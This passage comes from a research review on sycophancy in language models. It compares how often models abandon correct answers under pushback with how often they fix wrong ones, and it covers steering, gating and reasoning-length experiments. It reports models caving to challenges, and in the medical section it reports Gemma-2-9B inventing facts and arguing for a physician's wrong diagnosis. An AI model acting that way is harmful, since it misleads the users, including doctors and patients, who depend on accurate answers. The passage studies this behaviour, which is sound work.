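The first term is the accuracy the model gains by changing wrong answers, and the second is the accuracy it loses by changing correct ones. The two are equal when a = c / (c + k), so a challenge raises accuracy if initial accuracy is below that value.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 66% of 1,000 questions correctly. After the challenge, it corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong answers (a correction rate of 43.2%) and abandoned about 90 of its 660 correct ones (a cave rate of 13.6%), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At these rates, the break-even starting accuracy is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%, so a model that started at 80% would have become less accurate.

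This may have happened to OLMo-2-7B on a set of school science questions. Its accuracy started at 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and fell by 1.2 points, although a change that small could be due to chance.

Real users don't challenge every answer. Suppose they object to 30% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, and the model responds at the same rates as before. Each correction then counts three times as much relative to each cave, and Qwen3-4B's break-even point rises to 3 × 43.2 / (3 × 43.2 + 13.6), or 91%. If users objected mostly to correct answers, it would fall instead. The cave rate alone therefore can't show whether a model yields too much, because that also depends on how often its users' objections are right.

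Correction rates from different papers can measure different things. Seo and colleagues report an average of 53%, but their users supplied the correct answer, so the models only had to accept it. In Lee's study the user gave no hint, so the models had to find the correct answer themselves.

### Room to think again

Whether a challenge helps can depend on how much the model is allowed to write before its final answer. Lee compared short replies of at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) with full replies of up to 1,024.

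| Model and questions | Longest reply | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
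| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

When allowed longer replies, the models corrected far more wrong answers, but their cave rates changed much less. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look unable to benefit from criticism, or more resistant to pushback than it is. When OLMo-2-7B had to give its final answer immediately, it never switched, but with full replies it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers on the general questions.

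This is a reason to be cautious about the trade-off Shapira and colleagues found, because they asked the models for only the letter of an answer. Claude Opus 5 might accept more correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 might accept fewer wrong ones, if they could work through the question again first. Lee's models were much smaller, so we can't be sure of this from his results.

Lee also tested whether caving and correcting are linked inside the models. He trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to predict which wrong answers the model would change, then used it to predict which correct answers the model would abandon. This improved on predictions based only on how confident the model had been when replies were short, but not when they were full length. It seems that one general tendency to change answers drives both behaviours when the model can't finish reasoning, and that the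 reasoning in the reply matters more when it can.

Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, so uncertainty alone does not explain why it caved.

### Why steering suppressed both

If a single tendency controls whether a model changes its answer, weakening that tendency will prevent the model from correcting wrong answers as well as from abandoning correct ones. Lee saw this when he steered Qwen3-4B. He took the average difference between the model's internal states when it kept a correct answer and when it abandoned one, and added this difference to its internal state after its answer was challenged. At one steering strength, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same because the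 lost corrections offset the correct answers the model no longer abandoned.

Steering was less effective in the other models. The pattern for Qwen3-8B reduced caving only from 4.8% to 3.2%, and the one for OLMo-2-7B did no better than a random pattern. To save computing time, Lee steered the Qwen models only when they answered without reasoning, so we don't know whether steering would separate the two behaviours when these models reason before answering.

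A more selective approach steers the model towards keeping its answer only when that answer is probably right. Lee tried this with a gate, a classifier that estimates whether the model's first answer was correct. The gate raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. A perfect gate, based on whether each answer was actually correct, raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, the classifier missed most of the possible gain because it didn't identify the model's wrong answers accurately enough. An agent would have the same difficulty judging its own answers even if it had a perfect estimate of its user's reliability.

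### When reasoning doesn't rescue the answer

Reasoning step by step may not help if a model has already accepted someone's authority. Joswin and colleagues asked models to reason this way about medical questions after giving them a physician's wrong hint. In one case, a man with type 1 diabetes had gone three days without insulin, and the model had to predict the contents of his urine. Gemma-2-9B correctly reasoned that bicarbonate would be low, whether or not it was given the hint. But when given the hint, it still chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high.

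Other replies invented facts or built an argument for the physician's answer. Joswin and colleagues present these replies as examples and don't report how often each kind occurred, so the examples don't show how much reasoning helps on average.

The paper concludes that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. Its main evidence is a classifier that reads the model's answer from its internal state. Without a hint, the classifier identified the correct answer more than 90% of the time in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B. On questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, it did so only about 5% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This shows that the internal state now indicated the physician's answer. "Erased" seems too strong, though, because the model could still work out the correct facts about the diabetic patient but failed to use them when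 it picked an option.

If a doctor checks a mistaken diagnosis with such a model, it could agree with her and give a medical explanation for the mistake. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should be more open to correction than one for patients, who usually know less. That seems right on average, but an agent that gave every physician more weight because of their title would also accept more physicians' mistakes, and it would override a patient who correctly says she is allergic to a drug.

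### Reducing caving without losing corrections

Of the methods tested here, letting the model finish its reasoning comes closest to keeping useful corrections without increasing caving. On the science questions, it more than doubled Qwen3-4B's correction rate and left the cave rate at 3.6%. When Lee instead told the same model not to change its answer without a reason, neither rate changed measurably, but he tested this only with short replies.

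*Pushback in a Haystack* tests another simple method, beginning the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. This made models object to more of the false statements in students' and professors' requests. In English, some models then objected about as often as when a user directly asked whether the statement was true. But the method also sometimes made models object to true statements. An agent that used it would override more mistaken users but also some who were right.

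Shapira and colleagues consider separating sycophancy from useful updating an open problem and expect it to need targeted training. Such training would have to reward a model for accepting well-supported corrections as well as for resisting weak ones. If it only penalised giving in to users, a model could do well by rejecting every correction.

People may not notice when a model rightly disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* had 300 people rate false statements before and after reading a model's reply. After replies that objected only indirectly, English and German speakers rated the statement inaccurate about 29% of the time. When the reply said plainly that the statement was wrong, English speakers did so 47% of the time and German speakers 44%. Replies to requests involving such statements averaged 47 lines, and the objection usually took up only two or three.
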